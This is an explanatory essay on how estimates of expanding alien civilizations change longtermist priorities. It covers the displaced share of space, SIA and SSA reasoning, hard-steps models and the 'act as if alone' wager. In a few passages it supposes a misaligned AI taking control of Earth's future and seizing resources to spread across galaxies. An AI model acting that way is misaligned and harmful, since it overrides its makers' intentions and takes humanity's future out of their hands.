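# How beliefs about alien civilizations should shape priorities for AI values

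## Why would aliens affect what values AI should have?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Much of the case for it rests on the possibility that humanity's descendants will spread to other galaxies and vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far. That prospect is a large part of why longtermists care so much about preventing human extinction and about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Longtermists usually assume that if Earth's descendants don't settle those galaxies, nobody will, though few state this assumption.

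Alien civilizations may not exist. We see no sign of them, here or in the sky, an absence called the Fermi observation. But light takes a long time to cross the universe, so some may already be on their way without our having seen them, and others may start later. The aliens that matter for this question are civilizations, biological or run by AI, that spread across many galaxies and use the resources they reach. Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness*, call them "grabby" and assume in their model that they visibly change the regions they control and die out only if another such civilization displaces them. Estimates of how many there are differ widely.

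### Empty space or somebody else's

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Earth's descendants could reach 100 galaxies and would produce 10 units of value in each. In a rare-Earth world, where civilizations are so scarce that no other would use those galaxies, they would stay empty without us, so our reaching them is worth 1,000 units. In a crowded world, other expanding civilizations would take most of the galaxies if we didn't. If they would take all of them and produce 8 units in each, our reaching them is worth 200. If they would do exactly as well as we would, it is worth nothing, and if they would fill the galaxies with misery, it is worth more than 1,000.

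Suppose our descendants will settle 100 galaxies in any case, and somebody finds a way to make them produce 11 units of value per galaxy instead of 10. That adds 100 units in both the rare-Earth world and the crowded world, because the aliens don't get those galaxies either way. So the presence of aliens can greatly change how much our expansion is worth without changing how much it is worth to improve what our descendants do with their galaxies, and most of the debate stems from this difference.

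The philosopher William MacAskill wrote in a 2023 comment that if aliens would otherwise settle the region of space we could affect, preventing extinction is about "changing how interstellar resources are used, not whether they are used at all" (quoted in Riché 2025, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*). Toby Ord, also a philosopher, replied that we are more likely alone in that region, but granted that the alternative is quite plausible.

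Aliens don't lower the stakes just by existing. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a case where life on Earth dies out while an unrelated alien civilization carries on elsewhere. Greaves holds that this would still be an existential catastrophe, because we should care about how much value is destroyed, not what fraction of the cosmic total it is. This seems right. Aliens in a distant region live their lives whatever happens here, so they don't affect the size of the loss. But it could be affected by aliens who would move into the galaxies we had left unused. Greaves considers one definition on which the value of humanity's future is what the world would lose if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. On that definition, anything good the newcomers did with our share of space would have to be subtracted from the loss.

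### The space in question

The space at stake is limited because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the galaxies it could still reach lie within about 16.5 billion light years and number about 20 billion, less than 5% of those we can currently observe. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that probes from Earth could ever get to, is at most this big. The distance probes can cover is proportional to their speed, so the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. Probes could reach about half of that volume at 80% of the speed of light, the speed that Finnveden (2019) assumes in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, and a thousandth of it at 10%.

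A civilization that sets out today from 30 billion light years away can never affect Earth, but it could still compete with us for these galaxies. The region it can reach overlaps with ours, and its probes might get to the shared part first.

Ord's figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density forever. That assumption looks less certain than it did in 2021. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reviews galaxy measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. Combined with other data, these measurements appear to depart from the standard model of cosmology, though systematic errors could still explain some of the difference. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) describes one model in which the universe would eventually stop expanding and start to contract. For now, the expansion is still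 accelerating, as Lea (2026) reports in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. The count of 20 billion galaxies is therefore provisional. The choice between empty space and replacement doesn't depend on the exact count, but an end to the acceleration would change which civilizations could reach which galaxies.

### Why the arguments concern AI

Galaxies are typically millions of light years apart. A spacecraft that crosses such a gap has to keep working for millions of years, slow down when it arrives and build a new outpost from local materials. Ord thinks this would take very impressive engineering and would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans. Machines that can repair themselves and make their own decisions are much better suited to it. They would need that independence because, from a galaxy a billion light years away, getting an answer from home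 would take more than two billion years.

So what spreads, from Earth or from anywhere else, is probably advanced AI or something that depends on it. The writer Jim Buhler, whom Riché also quotes, uses "AGIs", short for artificial general intelligences, to cover both alien AIs and alien civilizations. If that is how expansion works, the AI's goals at departure greatly affect what happens afterwards in billions of galaxies. They may not settle everything, because, as Ord points out, a civilization's values could drift so far over billions of years that we might as well say a different civilization had replaced it.

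The second reason, which people tend to miss, is that a misaligned AI may expand into space too. Such an AI would take control of Earth's future and pursue goals its makers did not intend. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the AI would have a motive to acquire them. Finnveden treats such an AI as likely to colonize space. But a commenter on the forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, some of which involve no single agent with a plan, and that nobody should be more than 90% confident about what the world looks like afterwards.

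Still, if it is even fairly likely, human extinction and an empty region of space are different outcomes. Humans could die out and leave behind an AI that fills the reachable universe. Or humans could survive for a very long time without ever leaving the solar system, and the galaxies would be available to anyone else.

### Three outcomes, two things to change

Earth's future has three possible outcomes in this debate: an expanding civilization with good values, an expanding civilization under a misaligned AI, or no expanding civilization. How each outcome affects the galaxies Earth could reach depends on whether any other civilization would reach them.

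| What Earth produces | If nobody else would come | If others would come |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding civilization with good values | Good use of space that would have stayed empty | Good use of space that others would have had |
| Expanding civilization under a misaligned AI | The AI's goals in space that would have stayed empty | The AI's goals in space that others would have had |
| No expanding civilization | Empty space | The others' civilization |

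It is an open question how good or bad the middle row is. Greaves notes that an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AI is itself intelligent and sentient or goes on to create many beings with good lives. Many people expect a much worse outcome.

People who want to improve the far future can try to change two things. They can change whether Earth produces an expanding civilization, for instance by preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that would kill everyone. Or they can change what values that civilization has, and most alignment work belongs here. (A third option, changing what the aliens do, is mostly out of our hands.)

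Finnveden puts this into a formula. Let *s* be the amount of space Earth's civilization would get, *p* the probability that it survives long enough to get it, *v* the value it produces per unit of space, and *a* the value that aliens would produce per unit. Let *q* be the displaced share, the fraction of the space that others would otherwise have taken. The expected value of Earth's future is then

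*s* × *p* × (*v* − *q* × *a*).

Raising *v* by one unit adds *s* × *p*, which doesn't depend on *q* or *a*. Raising *p* adds value in proportion to *v* − *q* × *a*, which shrinks as aliens become more common or better. If *q* is zero, the formula has the same form as the two-factor model in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), where the value of the future is the chance of surviving times the value of the future if we survive. That model reasonably treats failure to survive as a future of near-zero value for us, but the galaxies we would have used may be worth more than that if aliens are in them.

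The two aims are easy to mix up when the subject is AI safety, so it helps to put probabilities on the three outcomes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Earth produces a good expanding civilization, a 40% chance that a misaligned AI expands, and a 20% chance that nothing does. Given that something expands, the odds that it has good values are 50%. Here are three things one might achieve:

- Halve the risk of extinction from pandemics and war, so that the chances become 45%, 45% and 10%. A good expanding civilization is now more likely overall, but given that something expands, the odds are still 50%.
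- Make alignment work better, so that they become 50%, 30% and 20%. Both figures improve, and the odds given expansion rise to about 63%.
- Give early AI systems a preference against colonizing space, so that some of the misaligned ones stay home and the chances become 40%, 30% and 30%. A good expanding civilization is no more likely than before. But the odds given expansion rise to about 57%.

Riché's Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is that little value is lost if Earth never produces an expanding civilization, because others would fill the space and use it about as well as we would. If so, Riché argues, longtermists should try to raise the chance that our civilization is good given that it expands, rather than the overall chance that it expands and is good, which is their current aim. By that measure, the pandemic work achieves nothing for the long run, while the preference against colonizing,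 which is Riché's own example, starts to look worthwhile. Whether the hypothesis is true is a separate question.

### Whose good counts

This reasoning adds up value across billions of galaxies, which not every ethical view does. The view that most naturally does is total consequentialism, which holds that the best act is the one with the largest expected sum of value, wherever and whenever it occurs. On this view, a happy life in a distant galaxy ten billion years from now counts as much as a happy life in Lisbon today, whether or not the one living it descends from humans. Finnveden explicitly assumes this view, and also that twice the space is worth twice as much. Someone who thinks the second billion galaxies add much less value than the first should expect different answers.

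Suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. Greaves observes that people who hold a strong version are less likely to think early human extinction would be bad. They may think that *v* and *a* in the formula are both negative, since any civilization of that size would contain a vast amount of suffering. The question is then whether we would do less harm with the space than aliens would.

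Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has little reason to be moved by any of these arguments. A pandemic that kills everyone is just as bad for its victims whether or not aliens reach the Andromeda galaxy millions of years later. Riché accepts this, and says that the near-term reasons for preventing nuclear war and pandemics would remain even if the long-term reasons mostly went away. Someone with a special loyalty to humanity also has little reason to be moved, because they wouldn't see an alien civilization as a replacement, however happy its members were.

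### The five arguments

For people who do care about the very long run and about beings anywhere, aliens have seemed to support some quite different conclusions.

1. Human survival matters less than longtermists suppose, because other civilizations would use most of the space anyway and might do about as well with it.
2. Human colonization of space is the lesser evil, because, as Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, if we stay at home we leave the resources to other species that may cause more suffering than we would.
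3. A misaligned AI does extra harm, because it would keep the space from aliens who might have used it well, whereas the post on alien colonization suggests that a pandemic would leave the space open to them.
4. We must race to build advanced AI or to expand, because rivals will otherwise take the space first or, as an opinion piece in the Daily Maverick (2024) warned, an extraterrestrial AI may find humanity defenceless.
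5. We should act as if Earth is alone, because our choices make the biggest difference in worlds where nobody else would fill the space, a line of thought that Tomasik examines in *Ranking Explanations of the Fermi Paradox*.

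## How common are expanding alien civilizations likely to be?

We see no alien civilizations, even though our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars and even a small chance of a civilization at each one would seem to produce many. This is the Fermi observation, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" It is the main evidence about how common expanding civilizations are.

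We have better evidence that expanding civilizations are absent from our own galaxy than from others. The G-HAT survey looked for galaxies where a civilization had turned much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious cases. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) treats this as evidence that such conspicuous civilizations are rare or absent, but suggests that expansion could be much harder to see. A quiet civilization in a distant galaxy might well go undetected. It is harder to believe that one took over the Milky Way and left no trace here, so it is safer to assume that none has reached us.

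### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

People usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: how many stars form each year, what fraction have planets, how many habitable planets each of those stars has, what fraction of habitable planets develop life, what fraction of planets with life develop intelligence, what fraction of intelligent species become detectable, and how many years they stay detectable. People tend to use a single best guess for each factor, and published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilizations.

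Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that these single guesses create the paradox. Suppose nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilization at any one star, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range and multiply, the galaxy comes out empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make civilizations very rare. Multiplying only the best guesses leaves out that possibility.

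The real factors are far more uncertain than that, especially the rate at which life starts. Nobody knows how much suitable chemistry a young planet has or how often that chemistry produces something that can evolve. Sandberg and colleagues therefore give this rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around one origin of life per habitable planet. The average number of civilizations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32. They get a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that we see nobody.

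How much the Fermi observation changes the estimate depends on what we take the observation to be. Failing to find signals from a thousand nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 39%. Failing to find galaxies full of waste heat raises it to 54% instead, given the paper's assumptions about how often civilizations reach that stage. If the observation is that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the chance rises to 85%, and the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way rises to 99.6%.

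The standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgment call, but a much smaller one would be hard to defend without knowing how life began. Even if every other factor is set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is still 32%.

The calculation has two limits as a guide to replacement. It counts only civilizations that exist and are detectable at a given time, but a civilization that starts a billion years from now could still take galaxies we had left unused. It also treats our own existence as no evidence about how easily civilizations arise. Many people think it is evidence, and most of the disagreement about crowded worlds comes from this question.

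### Hard steps and a deadline

Hanson and colleagues infer a much more crowded universe from how early we appeared. Their argument uses the idea of a hard step, which Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a development, perhaps the origin of life, that must happen before a civilization can evolve and that would on average take far longer than the planet stays habitable. If a planet needs one hard step, doubling the time available doubles its chance of success. If it needs *n* of them, the chance grows with the *n*-th power of the time, so with six hard steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

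On the rare planets that complete all the hard steps, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however hard each one was, with a similar interval left before the planet stops being habitable. Comparing one interval with the whole habitable window therefore gives an estimate of the number of steps. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four hard steps, while life took roughly 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about twelve. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

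The estimated number of steps is very sensitive to these durations. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025) cites a projection that Earth's biosphere will collapse in roughly 100 million years as carbon dioxide runs short. Using that figure in the same calculation gives more than forty steps.

The power law implies that if planets around small, dim stars called red dwarfs can support advanced life for as long as their stars shine, nearly all civilizations should appear there, far in the future. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting about two thousand times as long, so life on these planets would have vastly more time to get through the hard steps. Humanity, at 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, would be among the first 1% of civilizations. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we would be in roughly the first tenth, assuming six hard steps.

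Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that if expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise after that in an empty region. Any civilization that sees an empty sky, as ours does, would then have to be early.

Three pieces of data constrain the model. The first is the number of hard steps, which determines how steeply the birth rate of expanding civilizations rises over time. The second is the current date, which serves as a rough sample of when such civilizations start, assuming we have some chance of starting one within about ten million years. The third is that we see no such civilizations in the sky, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light. Slow expanders would appear as patches typically much larger than the full moon, whereas fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them coming.

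On these estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Given the model's density of galaxies, territories of that size would put neighboring civilizations very roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives a similar distance, on the order of a billion light years, based on earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson. Earth's share would be well under 1% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable.

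The model implies that civilizations that don't expand are likely to be rare too. If at least about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations goes on to expand, we shouldn't expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy.

### Two ways to count observers

Whether the time when humanity arose is evidence for aliens depends on how you reason from being a particular observer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in your situation it contains.

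Suppose a coin toss decided which of two universes exists. The sparse universe has one civilization at our stage, and it sees an empty sky. The crowded universe has 100 civilizations at our stage, of which ten are in our situation and 90 appear much later or can see aliens. Every civilization has the same number of people.

Under SIA, we compare the number of observers in our situation, which is ten in the crowded universe and one in the sparse universe. The odds are 10 to 1 for the crowded universe, so its probability is 91%. Under SSA, with everyone at our stage in the reference class, we compare the fraction of observers who are in our situation. This is a tenth in the crowded universe and all of them in the sparse one, so the odds are 10 to 1 for the sparse universe and its probability is 91%. If the reference class includes only people in exactly our situation, both universes fit equally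 well and the probability stays at 50%.

SIA favors worlds where civilizations arise easily, because those worlds contain more observers like us. If civilizations arise a thousand times more readily in one world than in another, it has a thousand times as many observers in our situation and gets a thousand times the weight. The weight stops growing only when expanding civilizations take up so much space that few observers still see an empty sky. SIA therefore favors worlds that are about as crowded as they can be without making our own observations unlikely.

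*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Tristan Cook, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) applies both SIA and SSA to an extended version of the Hanson model, using three sets of starting assumptions that range from optimistic to pessimistic about how easily life arises. With SIA, and leaving aside the possibility that we live in a simulation, the estimated chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% in all three cases. With SSA and a reference class of observers in civilizations that have not yet expanded, it was 64%, 85% and 92%.

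No consensus exists on which assumption is right. In SIA's favor, it treats life on Earth the way we would treat life on any other planet. If we picked a planet at random and found a civilization there, we would conclude that civilizations are fairly common, and SIA gives the same result when the planet happens to be ours. Against it, SIA lets someone become almost certain that the universe is crowded without looking through a telescope. SSA avoids this, but its answer depends on a reference class that nobody knows how to choose. (Finnveden prefers anthropic decision theory, which keeps ordinary probabilities but leads total consequentialists to the same choices as SIA.)

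### Are aliens the best explanation of our early date?

Cook points out that the Hanson argument implicitly uses SSA, and objects that it uses two different reference classes. To estimate the number of hard steps from the time Earth has left, we compare ourselves with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. To conclude that humanity is early, we compare ourselves with all advanced life, including life on planets that last for trillions of years.

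Under either class, our early arrival is less puzzling, even without appealing to aliens. If we use the narrow class, we can keep the high number of hard steps, but we are no longer especially early, because star formation is declining and all life on short-lived planets will appear within about 50 billion years. If we use the wide class, our presence on a short-lived planet is evidence that there are few hard steps or that long-lived planets are not habitable.

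Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replied that this mostly restates the original point. Hanson agreed that without a deadline we have to assume either few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets, but offered the deadline as an alternative to both assumptions. Hanson also criticized Cook's starting assumptions, in which the median numbers of hard steps were 0, 1 and 3 and the median limit on how long planets stay habitable was about 10 billion years. Hanson puts the median planet lifetime at 5,000 billion years. Hanson argued that an analysis that starts by treating many hard steps and long-lived planets as so unlikely can't show that the two are incompatible.

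In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cook conceded that the assumptions about hard steps were naive because they ignored biological reasons to think some steps are difficult. But Cook stood by the criticism about mixing reference classes, and used a simpler model to show that the deadline effect is real but weak. In one example, about 5,200 expanding civilizations exist by 20 billion years after the Big Bang, enough to set a deadline. Our observations are about 10,000 times less likely in that case than in a neighboring case with almost no aliens.

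A deadline doesn't remove the advantage of long-lived planets. If the universe became habitable at 5 billion years and the deadline falls at 20 billion, a long-lived planet could have 15 billion years to produce a civilization, about three times as long as Earth. With six hard steps, that makes it roughly 700 times as likely as Earth to produce one, so we would still be unusual in having appeared on a planet as short-lived as ours.

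Hanson is right that a deadline could explain why we appeared so early, but Cook's objection seems to deserve more weight, because our early appearance alone gives little reason to prefer aliens over the simpler possibility that red dwarfs are bad places for advanced life. Cook found that even when the starting assumptions strongly favored long-lived habitable planets, SSA still gave about a 58% chance that we are alone. But if we were certain that such planets can support advanced life, SSA would favor aliens as well. A commenter on the forum version of Cook's report added that small stars may support less life at any one time, which would partly offset their longer lifetimes.

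*Solar Hegemony* (2025) concludes that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like us. About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, and many have Earth-sized planets at the right distance for liquid water, yet we orbit a different kind of star. This conclusion counts against the earliness argument, but it isn't independent evidence, because both rely on inferences from our own position. Directly observing whether such planets keep their atmospheres would be more informative.

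### Finnveden's calculation

Finnveden's 2019 model estimates the displaced share *q* by combining SIA with the fact that no aliens have reached us. It doesn't rely on hard steps or an early date.

The unknown is *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce an expanding civilization. It is the product of three other fractions: the fraction of planets where life starts, the fraction of those where intelligence develops, and the fraction of intelligent civilizations that send probes to other galaxies. For the first, Finnveden uses the very wide distribution from Sandberg and colleagues but centers it on one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, to avoid assuming that life is common. The second ranges from 0.001 to 1, and the third from 0.0001 to 1.

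Finnveden next counts the planets from which a civilization could have reached us by now. The count starts from an estimate of how many Earth-like planets formed at each point in the past, and assumes that any civilization that arises on one does so about 4.55 billion years after the planet forms, give or take a billion. It also assumes that probes travel at 80% of the speed of light and stop occasionally to regain speed. Civilizations that started earlier could have come from farther away, so the sphere of possible origins is larger for earlier dates. Adding up the planets in all these spheres gives *N* = 1.74×10¹⁶.

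None of them sent anyone here. If each had a chance *f* of doing so, the probability that none did is (1 − *f*)^*N*. For *f* = 10⁻¹⁵ this is about one in 36 million, so values that high are practically ruled out. For *f* = 10⁻¹⁷ it is 84%, and for *f* = 10⁻²⁰ it is almost 100%. The Fermi observation therefore gives an upper limit on *f* but no lower limit. If we considered no other evidence, most of the probability would go to values so small that nobody else would ever use our galaxies, and *q* would be close to zero.

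Finnveden then applies an anthropic update, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the fraction of planets that develop life and the fraction of those that develop intelligence, because the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to both. The update excludes the fraction that expand, since expansion comes after our stage. It reduces the weight of low values of *f* in proportion to how low they are, and the median becomes 3.9×10⁻¹⁷.

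That number looks exact despite an initial uncertainty of a hundred orders of magnitude. This is because the SIA update favors higher values of *f*, the Fermi observation limits it to around 1/*N*, and the initial distribution is nearly flat over the small range in between. The median is then about 0.69/*N*, whatever the details of the starting assumptions. At that value, there is about a 50% chance that nobody would have reached us yet.

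Finnveden simulates a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, using about 100,000 random points to represent some 400 billion galaxies. The simulation runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old. At each step, a point may produce a civilization, which spreads at 80% of the speed of light, and the first civilization to reach a point keeps it. The simulation excludes any civilization that would have reached Earth by today. Finnveden then compares the civilizations' arrival times with those of probes that leave Earth now.

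At the median value of *f*, Earth is first to reach only 0.5% of its reachable universe, and others would eventually have reached nearly all of that. But Earth gets much more space at lower values of *f*, which still have some probability. Averaged over all values, Earth is first to reach about 5% of its reachable universe. If Earth never expanded, others would take 64% of that space and 36% would stay empty, so *q* is 0.64. (The post's summary rounds these figures to "around 70%" and 30%.) Less than 2% of the whole reachable universe would therefore go unused because of Earth's absence.

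Finnveden varied the assumptions to see how much *q* changes.

| Assumptions | Displaced share *q* |
|---|---|
| Base case | 64% |
| Probes can't regain speed on the way | 51% |
| We could see other civilizations from afar, and they travel at half the speed of light | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to develop | 60% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to develop | 73% |
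| Habitable planets form earlier, and civilizations develop quickly | 49% |
| Habitable planets form later, and civilizations develop slowly | 81% |

The speed of the probes makes no difference as long as they can maintain it. Faster probes enlarge the region we can reach, but they also enlarge the region from which others could have reached us, which lowers the estimate of *f* by the same factor. The timing of civilizations matters more, because their absence is stronger evidence that they are rare if most would have appeared before now. If most are still to come, many could later take space we would otherwise get.

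The range from 49% to 81% understates the uncertainty, because it comes from changing one or two assumptions within the same model. In the comments on the post, Finnveden expressed little confidence in the exact distribution of *f* and gave 30% to 95% as a believable range for *q*. The estimates also depend on two larger assumptions. The first is SIA, or a decision theory with similar implications, and the second is that travel between galaxies is possible and at least one civilization in 10,000 attempts it. If expansion is practically impossible, life could be everywhere without anyone having come here, and SIA gives much more weight to worlds like that. Finnveden sets those worlds aside because nobody in them, including us, can do much about distant galaxies.

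### What recent work changes

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a simpler model of how expanding civilizations fill the universe. It has only three parameters: how often an expansion starts in a galaxy, how fast it spreads and when the first one could have begun. If expansions could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, a rate of about one start per million galaxies would be enough to fill half the universe by now. If they spread at close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough.

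The formula also shows that only a narrow range of rates separates a nearly empty universe from a nearly full one. Going from 10% full to 99.9% full takes less than a seventyfold increase in the rate, while our uncertainty about that rate covers dozens of orders of magnitude. A half-full universe like the one in the Hanson model therefore looks like a coincidence. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) considers a universe where most regions are full but ours isn't, and calls this "a strong, contrived and unfounded assumption". The coincidence is less troubling under SIA, because observers who see an empty sky are most numerous in that narrow range, but someone who rejects SIA has good reason to find it contrived.

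New evidence also suggests that life starts easily. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) compares the hypotheses that life starts quickly or slowly relative to Earth's habitable lifetime. It accounts for the fact that we could hardly have observed a late start, since intelligence may take about four billion years to evolve after life begins. Microfossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of 3 to 1 in favor of a quick start, carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 9 to 1, and a recent estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago gives 13 to 1.

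That ancestor was already complex. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, it had a metabolism like that of modern microbes and an early immune system, and it lived among other organisms only about 200 million years after the first evidence of liquid water. Either evolution moved very fast, or some of it happened elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues had already suggested that early life might be so sophisticated because some hard steps took place before Earth existed. If so, the early date is much weaker evidence about how easily life begins.

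The statistics are also in dispute. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should judge the evidence from the standpoint of Earth before life began, when it was one Earth-like planet among others, and finds odds of more than 10 to 1 that life starts quickly. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) re-examines the calculation and notes that Kipping's earlier formula uses a different time window from the usual one. The usual window ends at the present because life has to begin before anyone can observe it.

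Sandberg and colleagues' Drake calculation starts with even odds that life arises more or less than once per habitable planet. Accepting 13 to 1 would cut the probability of the slower half from 50% to about 7%, and that half contains most of the scenarios in which we are alone. But if life arises easily, civilizations should have filled our galaxy by now, so the absence of visitors lowers the estimate of how common they are. The bottleneck may be something other than the origin of life. Planets like the early Earth could be rare, as Kipping allows, or intelligence could be.

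In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that intelligence is so improbable and propose that there may be no hard steps. Humans may have appeared when they did because Earth's surface only gradually became suitable for complex life, with each new stage following once conditions allowed it. If so, the power law would no longer hold, and we would lose the main reason to think we are early. Civilizations might be more common than the hard-steps model suggests, but the Hanson estimates of where they are and when we will meet them would have no basis.

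None of this changes Finnveden's figure much. Even if life or intelligence arises more easily than we thought, the upper limit on *f* stays the same because it is based on the absence of alien visitors. Evidence about timing could change *q* more. Kipping cites Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth, as a sign that rocky planets were already forming when the universe was under 3 billion years old. If habitable planets were common that early, *q* would be closer to 49% than to 64%, but a single system can't show that they were.

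The same reasoning applies to a future discovery of microbes on another planet. The discovery would mostly confirm what people who use SIA already believed about life, so it would barely change their *q*. But people who think we are probably alone because life almost never starts would lose their main reason for thinking so, and would need another explanation for why no aliens have reached us.

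## Should we act as if Earth is alone?

Even someone who thinks alien civilizations are probably common may have a reason to plan as if they are rare. Brian Tomasik sets out the argument on the website Reducing Suffering and credits it to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. If aliens are common, others might colonize space even if humans never do, but if aliens are rare, our choices could decide whether a vast region fills with life or stays empty. We have much more influence if aliens are rare, so according to the argument, that possibility should dominate our plans even if it is improbable.

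### The wager in numbers

Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a rare-Earth world and a 90% chance that we live in a crowded one. In the rare-Earth world, our descendants would settle 100 galaxies that would otherwise stay empty. In the crowded world, they would settle only 10, because aliens would reach the rest first. Aliens would take 9 of those 10 if our descendants never arrived. For simplicity, suppose also that aliens would use galaxies as well as we would.

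Preventing human extinction then adds 100 galaxies' worth of value in the rare-Earth world and one galaxy's worth in the crowded world. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 10 and 0.9, so about 92% of the expected benefit comes from the rare-Earth world, which has a 10% chance of being real.

The wager is much weaker for work that improves what our descendants do with their galaxies. Such work affects 100 galaxies in the rare-Earth world and 10 in the crowded one, regardless of who would otherwise have had them. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 10 and 9, so the rare-Earth world accounts for only 53% of the expected benefit.

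Tomasik gives an example with much longer odds, comparing two hypotheses. In the first, one in a trillion Earth-sized planets produces a technological civilization, which then has a 10% chance of colonizing space. In the second, one in 10,000 planets produces a civilization, but colonization is impossible for some unknown reason. Tomasik gives the second hypothesis a starting probability of only one in a thousand. But it implies 100 million times as many civilizations, so SIA, which favors worlds with more observers in our situation, makes it about 100,000 times as likely as the first. Tomasik argues that we should still act as if colonization is possible, because a colonized region of space would contain far more than 100,000 times as many beings as Earth does.

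In February 2015 Tomasik added a section to the original essay. It takes a different approach because the wager leaves out most of the people making the same decision.

### Everyone who makes the same choice

The wager includes the effects of only one Earth. But in a large enough universe, people exactly like us on other planets face the same decision with the same evidence, so they will do whatever we do. The more easily civilizations arise, the more of these copies there are.

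Suppose the crowded universe contains ten copies of our civilization for each one in the rare-Earth universe. The copies are far apart, and their neighbors are aliens who are not copies of us. If we decide to work on preventing extinction, the other nine copies do too, and together the ten add ten galaxies' worth of value instead of one. If we decide to improve how our descendants use their galaxies, the ten copies together improve 100 galaxies, as many as a single copy improves in the rare-Earth universe.

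The table shows how much of the expected benefit comes from the rare-Earth world.

| Aim | Counting one Earth | Counting all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | 92% | 53% |
| Improving how our descendants use their galaxies | 53% | 10% |

For the second aim, the two effects cancel exactly. Each copy in the crowded world has a tenth of the influence, but there are ten times as many copies, so the rare-Earth world gets no more weight than its 10% probability. For preventing extinction, part of the wager still holds, because each copy would mostly take space that aliens would otherwise have used.

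### Armstrong's decision theory

Armstrong (2011) developed a formal version of this reasoning in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under anthropic decision theory (ADT), you don't adjust the probabilities of possible worlds for the fact that you exist, and you choose as if you were deciding for everyone whose choice is linked to yours.

In one of Armstrong's examples, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads, or two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most each person should pay for it?

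Under SIA, the probability of tails is two-thirds, because tails produces two of the three possible people, so the coupon is worth about 67p. Under ADT, the probability of tails stays at one half, but each person knows that an identical person would make the same choice. If the price is *x* pounds, the expected total gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*,

which is positive as long as *x* is below two-thirds. The price is the same because SIA doubles the weight of tails in the probabilities, while ADT doubles it in the payoffs.

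They agree only because this buyer adds up everybody's gains. A buyer who cared about the average gain would count tails once, since two people who each gain 33p gain 33p on average. That buyer would pay at most 50p, the same as under SSA.

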